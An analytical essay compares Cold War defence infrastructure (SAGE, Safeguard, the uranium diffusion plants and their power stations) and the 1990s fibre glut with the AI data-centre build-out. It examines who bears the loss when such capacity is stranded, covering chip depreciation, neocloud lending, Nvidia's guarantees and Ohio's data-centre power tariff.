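The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949 and had aircraft that could reach the United States across the Arctic. American radars were so far apart that a bomber could pass between them undetected by flying low for about a tenth of its journey, according to a history by Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT set up to solve the problem. A committee under the MIT physicist George Valley proposed adding many more radars and a central computer to combine their signals as they arrived.

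Computer manufacturers dismissed Valley as a crackpot, but he found a suitable machine, Whirlwind, on his own campus. MIT had started building it for a Navy flight simulator, and its sponsor was about to abandon it. The air-defence project therefore began by finding a new use for unwanted computing capacity.

The finished network was called SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment). The usual estimate of its cost, given by IBM, which made its computers, is about $8 billion, or very roughly $90 billion in today's money. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that America's biggest technology companies are spending that much about every seven weeks in 2026. SAGE's 56 computers cost $30 million each, and together they made up about a fifth of the total, whereas computing hardware makes up about two thirds of the cost of an AI data centre.

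The main threat shifted from bombers to missiles before SAGE opened. The Soviet Union launched its first intercontinental missile in August 1957, and the first SAGE centre began work ten months later, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Air Defense*, an official military history. The centres were concrete blockhouses that could withstand only five pounds of blast pressure per square inch, so missiles could have destroyed them long before the bombers arrived. The Air Force wanted to put smaller, transistor-based computers underground, but the money went to American missiles. In December 1962, a year after the last SAGE direction centre opened, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara recommended closing six of them. By 1970 only six SAGE centres remained in the continental United States.

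SAGE lost most of its value because missiles, a worse threat than the bombers it was built to stop, made it much less useful against those bombers. The Soviet Union still had 195 heavy bombers and tankers in the early 1970s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Phasing Out*, a history of the Army's air-defence command. The command argued that the bomber threat had stayed about the same. But McNamara had told Congress in 1966 that without a defence against missiles, defences against bombers "would contribute very little".

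The remaining SAGE centres nonetheless kept their original computers until 1983. By then the Air Force often had to buy replacement vacuum tubes from countries in the Eastern bloc, the side SAGE was meant to defend against. The new computers were the size of a vending machine and did more than the old ones, which had taken up half an acre. A company with competitors could not have kept such old equipment for so long.

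Civil aviation took over some of the radar sites. By the early 1980s the Federal Aviation Administration ran the search radars at 36 of the 46 sites in a joint civil and military network, some of them former SAGE sites. The Air Force abandoned many remote stations, but it had to reopen a radar network along the Gulf coast after a Cuban aircraft flew undetected to New Orleans in 1971. An owner who demolishes unused capacity cannot bring it back this way.

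SAGE may have done more for the computer industry than for air defence. It provided 80% of IBM's computing revenue between 1952 and 1955, and IBM traces the first online airline reservation system and several advances in memory and programming to the project. IBM has an interest in that account, but other companies also learned a lot from SAGE. These benefits did little to reduce the government's loss, because the profits went to the companies.

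### Safeguard, closed as soon as it was ready

The Safeguard missile-defence system began in 1967 as Sentinel, which McNamara wanted to put around cities to stop a small Chinese attack. In 1969 President Richard Nixon reassigned it to defend America's own missile silos against the Soviet Union. The Army kept the large long-range radars designed for Sentinel. They were poorly suited to defending silos, because an enemy could attack the radars first and leave the interceptors unable to find their targets.

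After a 1972 treaty limited missile defences, the United States finished only the site in North Dakota, where 100 interceptors guarded 150 missiles. The site cost $5 billion, or perhaps $30–40 billion in today's money.

The Safeguard site became fully operational on September 28, 1975, according to the U.S. Army's *Safeguard achieves full operational capability*, or on October 1, according to other accounts. The House of Representatives voted to close it on October 2. *MSR Deactivation*, a page on a website about the site's history, rejects the common claim that it worked for only one day. The site had been in partial operation since April, and crews did not unplug the data-processing system that coordinated its defences until February 1976.

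The decision was also less sudden than the dates suggest. Pentagon studies had shown that Soviet missiles with multiple warheads could overwhelm the site, and during the debate Congress learned that the Pentagon had been planning for two years to close it in July 1976. The Army still wanted to run it for at least a year to learn lessons for a later system, which was an expensive reason to finish the site.

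The missile site had almost no other use, so its salvage value was close to the price of scrap. *SRMSC Post-Closure Activities*, an extract from a federal engineering record, says a contractor stripped the main control building of wiring and even stair rails. The work left openings through which groundwater flooded the building. When the Army took the land back in 1991, many of the buildings were beyond repair. An empty data hall would also deteriorate if nobody paid to keep it dry and secure.

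One expensive part survived, a separate radar about 25 miles away that could detect missiles coming over the North Pole at a range of 1,800 miles. Congress let it stay open, and the Air Force took it over. The radar kept its value because the Air Force needed early warning of attacks whether or not anyone could shoot the missiles down. Nvidia's H20 is the closest AI equivalent to a single-purpose weapon system, yet someone outside the market Nvidia designed it for still bought it.

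Safeguard and SAGE lost their purpose because the threat grew. A clearer case of a threat that faded is a later radar system that bounced signals off the upper atmosphere to find aircraft up to 2,000 miles away. The Air Force accepted the eastern half of the system in April 1990 and the western half at the end of that year. In March 1991, as the Soviet threat receded, officials recommended scrapping all of it. The Air Force ran the eastern half on a limited basis and put the western half into storage. The system had taken 15 years from the first contract, so its builders could not practically time its completion to the state of the rivalry.

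### The uranium plants that found new customers

Gaseous diffusion pumps a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. The lighter uranium atoms, which sustain a nuclear chain reaction, pass through slightly more easily, so the gas becomes a little richer in them at each barrier. Weapons need uranium in which about 90% of the atoms are the lighter kind, while most power stations need less than 5%.

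The United States opened three such plants: Oak Ridge in Tennessee in 1945, Paducah in Kentucky in 1952 and Portsmouth in Ohio in 1954. Officials chose the Portsmouth site partly for its water and reliable electricity, according to the Department of Energy's *Portsmouth Background*. PORTS Virtual Museum's *The Cold War and Portsmouth's Role* describes a policy of "security through dispersion", which required the site to be at least 150 miles from the other two plants. The United Arab Emirates now has a similar reason to spread out its AI campus.

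In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson announced that the United States would cut its production of enriched uranium by a quarter, and the plants stopped making it for weapons that year. The Portsmouth plant had been useful for that purpose for only ten years. It continued to make highly enriched uranium until 1991 because naval reactors still needed it, according to the Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, Ohio*.

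The enrichment plants went on to make reactor fuel, a fairly easy change because the process was the same. Operators could withdraw uranium before it reached weapons grade. PORTS Virtual Museum's *Uranium Enrichment* describes stations at Portsmouth designed to withdraw it at the enrichment levels commercial reactors needed. Paducah had originally made only slightly enriched uranium, as feed for the other two plants, so its product was already close to what those reactors required.

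Private customers for the government's uranium enrichment plants took years to arrive. American law did not let private companies own nuclear fuel until 1964, and they could not pay the government to enrich their uranium until 1969. The government owned the plants and had no lenders to repay, so it could run them below capacity in the meantime. A neocloud with debts to repay could not wait that long for customers.

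The Portsmouth plant enriched uranium until 2001 and the Paducah plant until 2013. By then other countries had centrifuges that needed only about a fiftieth of the electricity. The plants also faced new competition after the Cold War, when Russia began selling the United States uranium from dismantled warheads, diluted to make reactor fuel. AI capacity could face similar competition if a government or developer dropped out of the race, because its chips would still work and others could use them.

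The plants also left behind a long and expensive clean-up. The government expects the work at Paducah to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). An abandoned data centre may leave diesel tanks and old batteries, but its clean-up would be far smaller.

### The power stations that outlived their customer

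The diffusion plants used so much electricity that utilities had to build power stations for them. In 1952 a group of utilities formed the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation to supply Portsmouth. The corporation built two coal-fired stations, Kyger Creek in Ohio and Clifty Creek in Indiana, with a combined capacity of about 2.4 gigawatts. Paducah drew much of its power from two more coal-fired stations, Joppa in Illinois and Shawnee in Kentucky.

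These stations were much less specific to the rivalry than the plants they served, because their power could go to any home or factory on the grid. The government's contract for power from the two Ohio Valley stations ended in 2003, and the utilities that owned the company took the output themselves. Joppa ran until 2022, nine years after Paducah stopped enriching uranium.

The Ohio Valley stations had other users and were never stranded in the way the Safeguard site was, but they later lost money. When cheap natural gas pushed down electricity prices in the 2010s, the stations often cost more to run than their power was worth. A 2019 Ohio law made electricity customers across the state cover part of the losses until legislators ended the charge in 2025. Those customers had no part in the decision to build the stations. Most were born after the stations opened in 1955, and many lived nowhere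 near Portsmouth.

### AI data centres on the old sites

All three places that had diffusion plants are now candidates for AI data centres. The Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025) lists Paducah and Oak Ridge among four federal sites, and Portsmouth followed in March 2026.

SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese group SoftBank, plans to develop 10 gigawatts at Portsmouth, about four times the capacity of the two coal-fired stations built for the uranium plant. OpenAI has agreed to lease about 8 gigawatts for 20 years (Forster, 2026, *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*). The first 800 megawatts, due in 2028, would run mainly on power from the existing grid.

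That power is available partly because the uranium plant closed. *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes SB Energy's statement to investors that the transmission lines have room "in part because of the retirement" of the plant. If the first building opens on time, the grid connection will have a major new use 27 years after enrichment stopped. The machinery it used to supply is now waste for the government to clear away.

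However, the old site provides less of the new campus than its name suggests. The 800 megawatts are 8% of the plan, and most of the rest depends on 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired power that SB Energy described in November as "not yet financed or constructed". The early buildings may not stand on the old site, where the clean-up continues. SB Energy's permit applications covered private land nearby, and in November it halved the proposed project area after concerns about cultural sites (Forster, 2026, *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations*). Satellite pictures from late October and early November showed cleared ground but no foundations.

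The investment firm Brookfield plans a 1.8-gigawatt data-centre campus at Paducah, with its own gas plant and batteries, at a cost of about $100 billion. It should be complete in 2031, 18 years after the uranium plant closed. w.media's *US DOE partners with Brookfield, NextEra* (2026) lists transmission capacity, water supply, fibre links and land as the site's attractions for data centres. Except for the fibre, much the same things drew the uranium programme to the Ohio Valley in the 1950s.

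These projects are weak evidence that peacetime demand will keep strategic capacity from being stranded, since the government promotes them as part of another rivalry. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, said converting federal sites would "ensure the United States wins the A.I. race". But the tenant at Portsmouth is a company with paying customers, and neither SAGE nor Safeguard had any.

### The fibre glut

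In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid fibre-optic cable for an internet that they believed was doubling in size every 100 days. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T showed in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998) that traffic was doubling about once a year. Over three years, the difference is enormous:

2^(3 × 365 ÷ 100) ≈ 2,000 times, against 2³ = 8 times

A company that planned for three years of growth at the faster rate would have prepared for about 250 times the traffic that arrived. Engineers also learned to send many colours of light down one fibre at once, which added to the surplus by greatly raising the capacity of cable already in the ground. In 2002 the *Wall Street Journal* reported an estimate that carriers were using only 2.7% of the installed fibre.

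Many of the network owners failed. Global Crossing, which had built a network of undersea and land cables, went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $22 billion of assets on its books. Two Asian companies, Hutchison Whampoa of Hong Kong and Singapore Technologies Telemedia, agreed to buy 61.5% of the reorganised company for $250 million. Hutchison withdrew in 2003 after American officials raised security concerns, and the Singapore company took the whole stake. A security rivalry can therefore shrink the resale market even for assets built in a purely commercial boom.

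The cables remained usable after the companies that built them failed. Buyers who had paid very little for them could profit while charging prices that had ruined the builders, and online video and cloud computing later filled much of the spare capacity. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* makes the same distinction about the dot-com boom as a whole. Investors overvalued many companies, but internet infrastructure later became central to the economy.

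Cable could sit unused until these customers arrived because fibre needs little except protection from damage. The owner of a "dark" fibre, one that carries no light, can leave it in the ground and buy the equipment for its ends when a customer appears. A data hall full of chips is different, although an empty one with a grid connection is fairly similar to dark fibre.

### Seven points of comparison

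| | SAGE | Safeguard | Diffusion plants | Fibre | AI capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Civilian demand** | For some radar sites | Almost none | Large, but years late | Large, but years late | Large already |
| **Lifetime** | 25 years | Months, except one radar | 47 years at Portsmouth, 61 at Paducah | Decades | 4–6 years for chips, 15–25 for buildings |
| **Resale market** | None | Scrap | None for the machinery | Deep discounts | Active, where the law allows |
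| **Who paid** | Government | Government | Government, with utilities for some power stations | Shareholders and lenders | Mostly companies and their lenders |
| **Dependence on foreign supply** | Little at first, then vacuum tubes | Little | Some imported uranium | Little | Heavy |
| **Speed of obsolescence** | Outdated before it opened | Outdated before it opened | Slow | Slow for cable, fast for equipment at its ends | Fast for chips, slow for grid connections |
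| **Effect on the power grid** | Small | Small | Very large | Small | Very large |

AI capacity differs from the Cold War projects mainly in its civilian demand. A new AI data centre can earn money from the day it opens, whereas it took years for there to be enough reactors to use the diffusion plants' enriched uranium. Civilian demand has also made the AI build-out far larger than anything a government would have paid for alone, so a fall in commercial demand could strand much more equipment than the end of any weapons programme did.

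Who pays for equipment affects how long it stays in use after it is outdated. Taxpayers funded SAGE's vacuum-tube computers for 25 years because the Air Force had no competitors to undercut it. Companies have reason to replace old chips much sooner, at least where power is scarce. Private funding should therefore make operation less wasteful, but a privately funded builder can also go bankrupt before new demand arrives, as Global Crossing did.

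Dependence on foreign supply is a new weakness. Once the Air Force had built SAGE, no other government could easily stop it working. Nearly all of the most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, and a data centre outside the United States often needs an American licence each time it replaces its chips, which it has to do every few years. The United States also imported uranium in the 1950s, but it could stockpile the metal for years without loss of quality.

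Equipment can become obsolete because something else does its job better or because the job itself becomes less useful. IBM's 1958 transistor computer did the same job as SAGE's machines in less space, while the Soviet missile made that job less useful. AI chips face the first kind of obsolescence every year, and a careful owner allows for it. The second kind is harder to plan for, and could come from a training method that made huge linked clusters unnecessary.

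AI's effect on the grid looks more like that of uranium enrichment than that of any earlier computer project. The three diffusion plants together probably used close to a tenth of America's electricity at their peak in the late 1950s. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* cites an International Energy Agency figure of 485 terawatt-hours for the world's data centres in 2025. If the United States accounted for 45% of that, its data centres used about 218 terawatt-hours, or roughly 5% of the country's electricity. Data centres could match the diffusion plants' peak share within a few years, and much of the new demand is also concentrated at a few enormous sites.

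### Is AI capacity safer because anyone can use it?

This claim fits land and grid connections best. Portsmouth's grid connection passed from uranium enrichment to computing, though nobody had planned this, and a factory could have used it instead. The claim also fits most chips, since the same processor can serve a bank, a film studio or a government laboratory.

Few other customers would pay extra for the fast networks of large clusters or the secure halls of defence agencies. Chips have a wider market, but it is limited to customers the law allows, which in Malaysia now excludes many Chinese customers.

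The fibre glut shows a more basic weakness in the claim. Anybody could use the cables, but their owners still went bankrupt because too many companies were selling the same thing at once. Having other possible customers protects an owner when one customer leaves, but it helps little when prices fall for everyone. This is why the chips in the hypothetical 100-megawatt site lost far more value when rents fell everywhere than when only the location failed.

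### Is it riskier because chips age in years?

Chips do make waiting expensive. Suppose that a chip's potential earnings fall by 30% a year over a life of five years. If it has no work for the first three years, it misses:

(1 + 0.7 + 0.49) ÷ (1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.343 + 0.240) ≈ 79% of its lifetime earnings

A cable that lasts 25 years and could earn the same amount every year loses only 12% of its potential earnings if it sits unused for three years. Fibre could still be useful after a long gap between its planned use and its eventual one, but today's AI chips and their network equipment could not.

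However, a long-lived asset is worth little without a later use. Safeguard's concrete could have lasted for generations, but it was nearly worthless in 1976. Owners also recover their money sooner on a short-lived asset if the early years go well. An owner who loses confidence in AI after a few years can choose not to buy the next set of chips, but still has to recover most of the building's cost.

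| Layer | Safer because others can use it? | Riskier because it ages fast? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, where the law allows | Yes |
| Fast network | Only for other large clusters | Yes |
| Building and cooling | Mainly for other data-centre tenants | Partly, because new chips may need different cooling |
| Land and grid connection | Yes | No |
| Dedicated power plants | Yes, if a line reaches the grid | No |

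Chips are the easiest equipment to pass on but also the most costly to leave idle, so the claims have opposite implications for them. A quick transfer matters more for chips than a long life. If a chip's user leaves while computing is scarce, the owner can find another within weeks. In a glut, the chip may sit idle, and it will lose a large part of its remaining value in the first year.

Neither claim is much help in judging the risk from power plants, which can last far longer than the contracts that justify them. OpenAI's 20-year leases at Portsmouth would end around 2050, while a gas plant that opens in the early 2030s could run for years after that. SB Energy has promised to make surplus power available to the grid, according to the Department of Energy. Other customers will welcome that power if electricity is scarce then, but if it is plentiful, Ohio could again have large power stations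 that have lost their main customer and can't cover their costs.

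## Who pays for stranded capacity, and what limits the loss?

When the Ohio Valley power stations became unprofitable, electricity customers who had no say in building them paid part of the loss. The loss from a failed AI data centre falls on several companies before it reaches the public. How much each company absorbs depends on its contracts and on how much money it has.

### One failed project

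Suppose a property company builds the hypothetical 100-megawatt site for $1.4 billion, including land, power and cooling. A neocloud leases it for 15 years and fills it with $3 billion of chips and network equipment. An AI developer rents all the chips under a take-or-pay contract. Banks lend 70% of each sum. Both borrowers repay in equal instalments, the neocloud over four and a half years and the property company over 15. After two years the developer no longer needs the chips.

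If the developer is solvent, it bears nearly all of the loss, because it must keep paying until its contract ends. If it goes bankrupt, the neocloud loses its only income and soon defaults on its loan and its lease. The neocloud's lenders take the chips, and the property company is left with an empty hall.

The table shows how much of the loss each party bears if the bankrupt developer pays nothing more. The totals come from the two invented cases in the earlier 100-megawatt example.

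| Who loses ($ million) | If nobody wants a data centre there | If chip rents fall to $1 an hour everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Neocloud | 300 | 330 |
| Lenders on the chips | 0 | 670 |
| Property company | 380 | 380 |
| Lenders on the building | 440 | 290 |
| Total | 1,120 | 1,670 |

The neocloud still owes $1,170 million on the chips. If the problem is limited to the location, the chips sell for $1,200 million and the chip lenders recover everything. If rents fall everywhere, the chips are worth $500 million, so the neocloud loses its entire stake and the chip lenders lose $670 million. The building's lenders lose money in both cases because the building can't be moved.

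A chip maker that had guaranteed the building loan would bear the $290 million or $440 million loss instead of the lenders. If the utility built a power line for the site and the customer's deposit doesn't cover the cost, the regulator may let the utility recover the rest from its other customers. Governments lose tax revenue and any money they lent, and may face pressure to rescue a company they consider strategically important.

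### How safe is a long contract?

In November 2026 Fortune reported that an Anthropic securities filing disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is a third more than America's biggest technology companies are likely to spend in 2026. It equals about 13 years of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter level of $17 billion a quarter, although that quarterly revenue had grown from $1.4 billion a year earlier.

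Suppliers can show such contracts to lenders as future income, which makes their projects easier to finance. But it also means that one customer's failure could hurt many suppliers at once.

Some commitments also have conditions. *Huang told Nscale to 'try less sleep'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic can withdraw from a data centre planned by the neocloud Nscale if the funding misses a deadline. Nvidia was in talks to guarantee billions of dollars of Nscale's debt. A customer's commitment helps a builder borrow, but Anthropic's commitment depends on Nscale securing the funding in time.

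Many neoclouds have customer contracts much shorter than their own leases. A lawyer quoted by the law firm Haynes Boone (2026) said that neoclouds sign 15-year leases while their customers commit for three years at most. Such a neocloud must cover at least 12 years of rent with contracts it hasn't yet signed. The lawyer was especially worried because many of the largest customers are big cloud companies that rent from neoclouds only until their own data centres are ready.

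### Lending against chips

A neocloud often sets up a separate company to own the chips and borrow against them. If that company defaults, its lenders can seize the chips. Under a non-recourse loan, they generally can't claim the neocloud's other assets.

Interest rates depend heavily on who is expected to pay for the computing. The loans and leases below come from company filings analysed in *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

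| Borrower | Interest rate | What the lender relies on |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, $8.5 billion | 7% | Equipment that serves Meta, and Meta's contract |
| SpaceX, lease of up to $51.3 billion | 8.28% | SpaceX's credit, and 15% of the cost in advance |
| CoreWeave, $2.6 billion | 11% | Chips, and CoreWeave's own guarantee |
| Fermi | 12.3–16.9% | Power equipment at a site whose only prospective tenant has signed a non-binding letter |

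CoreWeave, a large neocloud, pays four percentage points less interest on the loan backed by Meta's contract than on the one it guarantees itself. The loans date from different months, so Meta's contract may not account for the whole gap. Still, lenders seem to trust a rich customer more than the chips' resale value.

They also protect themselves by lending less than the full cost and asking for it back quickly. CoreWeave's $2.6 billion loan covers 70% of the cost of the chips, and it will repay the money over about four and a half years. Whether this is enough depends on how fast the chips lose value. In the earlier example of a chip whose earnings fall by 30% a year, the earnings still to come after two years equal about 39% of its cost. By then the outstanding loan is:

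70% × (2.5 ÷ 4.5) ≈ 39% of the original cost

The loan and the chips are then worth about the same, so the neocloud's 30% no longer protects the lenders. If rents fell any faster, the chips would be worth less than the loan. SpaceX's lease covers 85% of the cost over 4.75 years, so 49% of the cost would still be owed after two years. Its lenders are relying on SpaceX to pay, whatever the chips are worth.

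*Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) argues that chips lose value faster than borrowers repay their loans. It cites a fall of about 57% in short-term H100 rents between the second half of 2023 and October 2025, or a little over 30% a year. But its figures stop before the rise in rents in autumn 2026, and a lender that received large repayments while rents were high may have been safe by the time rents fell.

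Lenders who seize the chips may still not recover their money. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) reports that if Elon Musk's AI company xAI defaults on a $5 billion loan, the lenders can take over its 200,000-chip cluster near Memphis and rent it out. McNulty points out that the cluster's value depends partly on the engineers who know how to keep it running, and they may leave. This argument relies partly on the 9% annual failure rate that Zeoli disputed, but losing experienced staff would be a problem even if the chips rarely broke.

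Lenders can worsen a fall in chip prices. Compute Law Blog explains that some can demand more collateral or early repayment when the chips' value drops. If many borrowers face these demands at once, they may all have to sell chips into the same weak market.

### Nvidia as guarantor

Nvidia's guarantees for its partners could cost it up to $118 billion, though it had paid nothing under them by October 25, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* gives a higher total and calls Nvidia "something of a central bank" for neoclouds. The two totals probably count different kinds of support.

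The largest guarantee, of up to $105 billion, covers the first 4.25 gigawatts of the campus that SB Energy plans to build for OpenAI at Portsmouth. *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) describes what happens if OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent. SB Energy must first try to find another tenant at the same price and, if it can't, try to sell. Nvidia pays only the remaining shortfall against a guaranteed minimum value, and OpenAI must then reimburse it. If the guaranteed value were $10 billion and a new tenant's lease were worth $6 billion, Nvidia would pay $4 billion.

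OpenAI has promised to reimburse Nvidia, but it couldn't repay much if it became insolvent, which is the case that matters most. Nvidia's guarantee protects SB Energy's lenders while OpenAI is a risky tenant. It ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating, according to the company filing quoted in Universal Asset Owners' *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026), an investor newsletter.

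Accounts differ on what the guarantee covers. Dina says it covers the value of the buildings and not OpenAI's rent. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* says it also supports "defined portions of lease and power payments". The cap fits Nvidia's description better, since it comes to about $25 billion per gigawatt, while Epoch AI estimates that everything except the computing equipment costs $14 billion.

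The guarantee gives little protection to a half-built site because it takes effect in stages as data centres open between 2028 and 2030. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November that financing, land, power and computing purchases must be under way before the guarantee applies. If the project stops during construction, the loss therefore falls mainly on SB Energy, its lenders and its investors, including Nvidia, which has agreed to invest $1.5 billion.

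Nvidia earned about $65 billion in the quarter to October 2026, so at that rate it could pay the full $105 billion from less than two quarters' profit. But OpenAI is most likely to fail when demand for AI computing is weak, and Nvidia's profits would probably be falling then too. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell by about 4.5% during the day in July when reports suggested a guarantee of up to $250 billion. Investors were worried about circular financing, in which a supplier funds or guarantees its own customers.

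Nvidia says the arrangement is not circular because OpenAI will pay the rent. It also expects $150–200 billion in revenue from each generation of equipment at the site. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) puts Nvidia's profit margin at 75%. At that margin, the first generation would earn Nvidia at least $110 billion before other expenses, more than the most the guarantee could cost it. The deal could therefore be profitable for Nvidia even if the buildings later lost most of their value.

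### Why utilities build for customers who may not come

A utility has to build power lines for forecast demand, because if it starts too late, finished data centres will have no power. AEP Ohio (2025), the utility for Columbus and much of southern Ohio, said in a letter to 36 proposed sites that it could not serve any of them reliably before about the end of 2031. They all depend on a new high-voltage line from Indiana or a similar project. American utilities usually earn a regulated return on what they invest, so they have little reason to prefer a low forecast.

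Developers inflate demand forecasts when they apply in several places to find the quickest connection. Suppose three developers each want one 500-megawatt site, and each applies in four places. Utilities receive requests for 6,000 megawatts, although the real demand is 1,500, and no single utility can tell which of its applicants will build.

Before AEP Ohio changed its terms, developers had proposed about 30,000 megawatts of projects beyond those with signed agreements, according to News From The States. Central Ohio's peak demand in 2023 was about 4,000 megawatts. Once applicants had to pay for a study and faced long commitments, requests fell 57%, to 13,023 megawatts. Duplicate and speculative requests probably explain much of the fall, though some developers with real customers may have left because of the cost or the wait.

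### The bill for unused power in Ohio

The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio, the state's utility regulator, approved the new terms in July 2025 to protect other customers from the cost of underused power lines (PUCO, 2025). It chose a settlement supported by its own staff, AEP Ohio, the state's consumer advocate and Walmart, among others, over one backed by Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The commission wrote in its order that data centres "pose a different type of risk", according to EPRI, an electricity research institute.

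AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* applies to new sites of 25 megawatts or more.

| Term | What the data centre must do |
|---|---|
| Length of contract | Commit for up to four years of growing use, plus eight more |
| Minimum demand | Pay for up to 85% of the power it reserved |
| Deposit | Provide half of all its minimum charges as security, unless it has a high credit rating and ample cash |
| Early exit | Stay for five years after the growth period, then pay three years of minimum charges |
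| Transfer | Pass on no more than 25% of its reserved power, without making a profit |
| Cancellation before connection | Repay the cost of local works |

Take a developer that reserves 200 megawatts for two halls but fills only one, so it uses 100. For a site this large, the minimum is 57.5 megawatts plus everything reserved above 75, up to a limit of 85% of the total:

57.5 + (200 − 75) = 182.5 MW, which is above the limit of 0.85 × 200 = 170 MW

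AEP Ohio therefore bills the developer for 170 megawatts of demand. Under the previous tariff's 65% minimum, described by the law firm Vorys, it would have billed for 130 megawatts. Demand charges cover network capacity, and electricity is billed separately.

If the demand charge were $10 per kilowatt a month, a round number chosen for illustration, the bill would be:

170,000 kW × $10 = $1.7 million a month

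If AEP Ohio charged only for the power used, the same developer would pay $1 million a year, which is $8.4 million less. A 100-megawatt hall full of chips costs about $850 million a year, so the extra $8.4 million would hardly discourage a developer with a paying tenant.

The deposit is a stronger deterrent to speculators. At the same assumed rate, minimum charges over a 12-year contract would total about $220 million, and a developer without strong credit would have to provide about $110 million of security at signing. The right to leave early is worth little, because the exit fee covers three years of charges and only three years of the contract remain when a customer can first leave. According to Power Magazine, AEP Ohio is to pass the money from any exit fees and seized deposits to its retail customers, subject to the regulator's approval.

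The tariff does not fully protect other customers. A developer that cancels must repay the cost of the local works, but the new line from Indiana is a separate regional project. Customers have historically shared the cost of such projects, according to Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026). If many of the 36 sites were cancelled after construction began, other customers could have to pay for much of the line.

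The tariff doesn't cover the cost of power stations either. PJM, which runs the grid across 13 states including Ohio, holds auctions to secure generating capacity for future years. Crosier, Onghai and Sircar (2026), in *AI for AI*, report that PJM's independent monitor attributed 40% of the costs in the December 2025 auction to data centres expected in 2027 and 2028. Homes and businesses will pay part of that cost even if some of those data centres never open. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* notes that households haven't borrowed to fund the AI boom as they did in housing bubbles, but they are still exposed to it through their electricity bills.

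The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) argues that the tariff will drive data centres to other states. It might, but Ohio loses nothing if the project that leaves was only a duplicate request. Other places are also tightening their terms. Virginia's main utility has proposed 14-year minimum contracts, and Ireland requires new data centres to provide generation or storage to match the power they request, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*.

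Public money can also help fund the power supply. At Portsmouth, $33.3 billion of Japanese funding under a trade agreement with the United States is due to help pay for the planned gas-fired plants, though Cape Fear Advisors notes that the government funding agreement is still unsigned. If the plants later lost their main customer, Japanese public lenders could bear some of the loss.

### What would make the loss smaller?

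Building in stages lets a developer stop before it has spent everything. The developer in the Ohio example would save the $4.4 billion cost of the second hall if it waited for a tenant. But it would still pay for 170 megawatts of power because it had reserved 200, so staging works best when the power contract has stages too. A developer that waits to reserve power or chips, though, may lose its place to a rival.

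A hall can also be built to accommodate several kinds of chips, with spare cooling and power equipment and room to rearrange the racks. If this added 10% to the cost of everything except land and computing equipment, it would cost about $130 million on a 100-megawatt site. If a less adaptable hall would lose $800 million when its tenant left, the extra spending would be worthwhile only if it had at least a one-in-six chance of preventing that loss. The first half of the Portsmouth campus is restricted to Nvidia's chips, even if its buildings could accommodate others, which rules out any replacement tenant that wants to install a competitor's.

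A shorter lease protects the tenant but moves the risk to the owner. Owners will ask for higher rent, and their lenders may refuse to finance the building. Rents on short contracts were much higher in October 2026, which suggests that flexibility is expensive, though the difference also reflected an expectation that rents would fall.

The right to sublet reduces the total loss more, because it can put idle chips back to work. But the owner gives up some control over who uses the site, and under the November export rule someone must check the new customer's ownership. A tenant that sublets cheaply also competes with the owner's other halls. AEP Ohio's ban on profit from transferred power discourages developers from reserving connections to resell them, but it gives a developer with spare power less reason to offer it quickly.

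Longer transition periods in export rules would give owners time to replace banned tenants. The November rule allows existing data centres 90 days. But if they had a full year, a Chinese developer could keep using a 100-megawatt site for nine more months. A site with 72,000 H100-class chips could do about 7 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, enough for more than 30 training runs the size of GPT-4's. Regulators could prevent much of that training by allowing only inference during the extra time, although they would then have to check what the chips were doing.

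Finally, a government could act as buyer of last resort and promise to rent capacity that nobody else wants. This would go further than China's national computing network, which tries to find customers for idle chips. The price would largely determine how much of the loss the government took on. At $2.10 per chip-hour, it would pay about $1.3 billion a year for a 100-megawatt site and guarantee that builders recovered the cost of their chips over four years. At $0.50, it would pay about $315 million, which would keep the chips running for universities or public agencies but leave most of the loss with investors. Even the lower price would waste money if the government had no useful work for the chips.

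### Does sharing the loss lead to overbuilding?

A builder takes more risk when somebody else will bear part of the loss. Suppose a project costs 100 and will return either 140 or 40, with equal chance. It returns 90 on average, so nobody should build it. But suppose the builder puts in 30 and borrows 70 with a non-recourse loan. Ignoring interest, the results are:

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Average profit or loss |
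|---|---|---|---|
| **Builder, after putting in 30** | 70 | 0 | +5 |
| **Lender, after putting in 70** | 70 | 40 | −15 |

A careful lender would refuse the loan or demand a repayment of 100 in the good outcome to make up for the loss in the bad one. The builder would then receive only 40 in the good outcome, or 20 on average, and would not go ahead. But if a third party guarantees the loan without charging a fee, the lender is protected on the original terms and the project goes ahead. The guarantor loses 15 on average.

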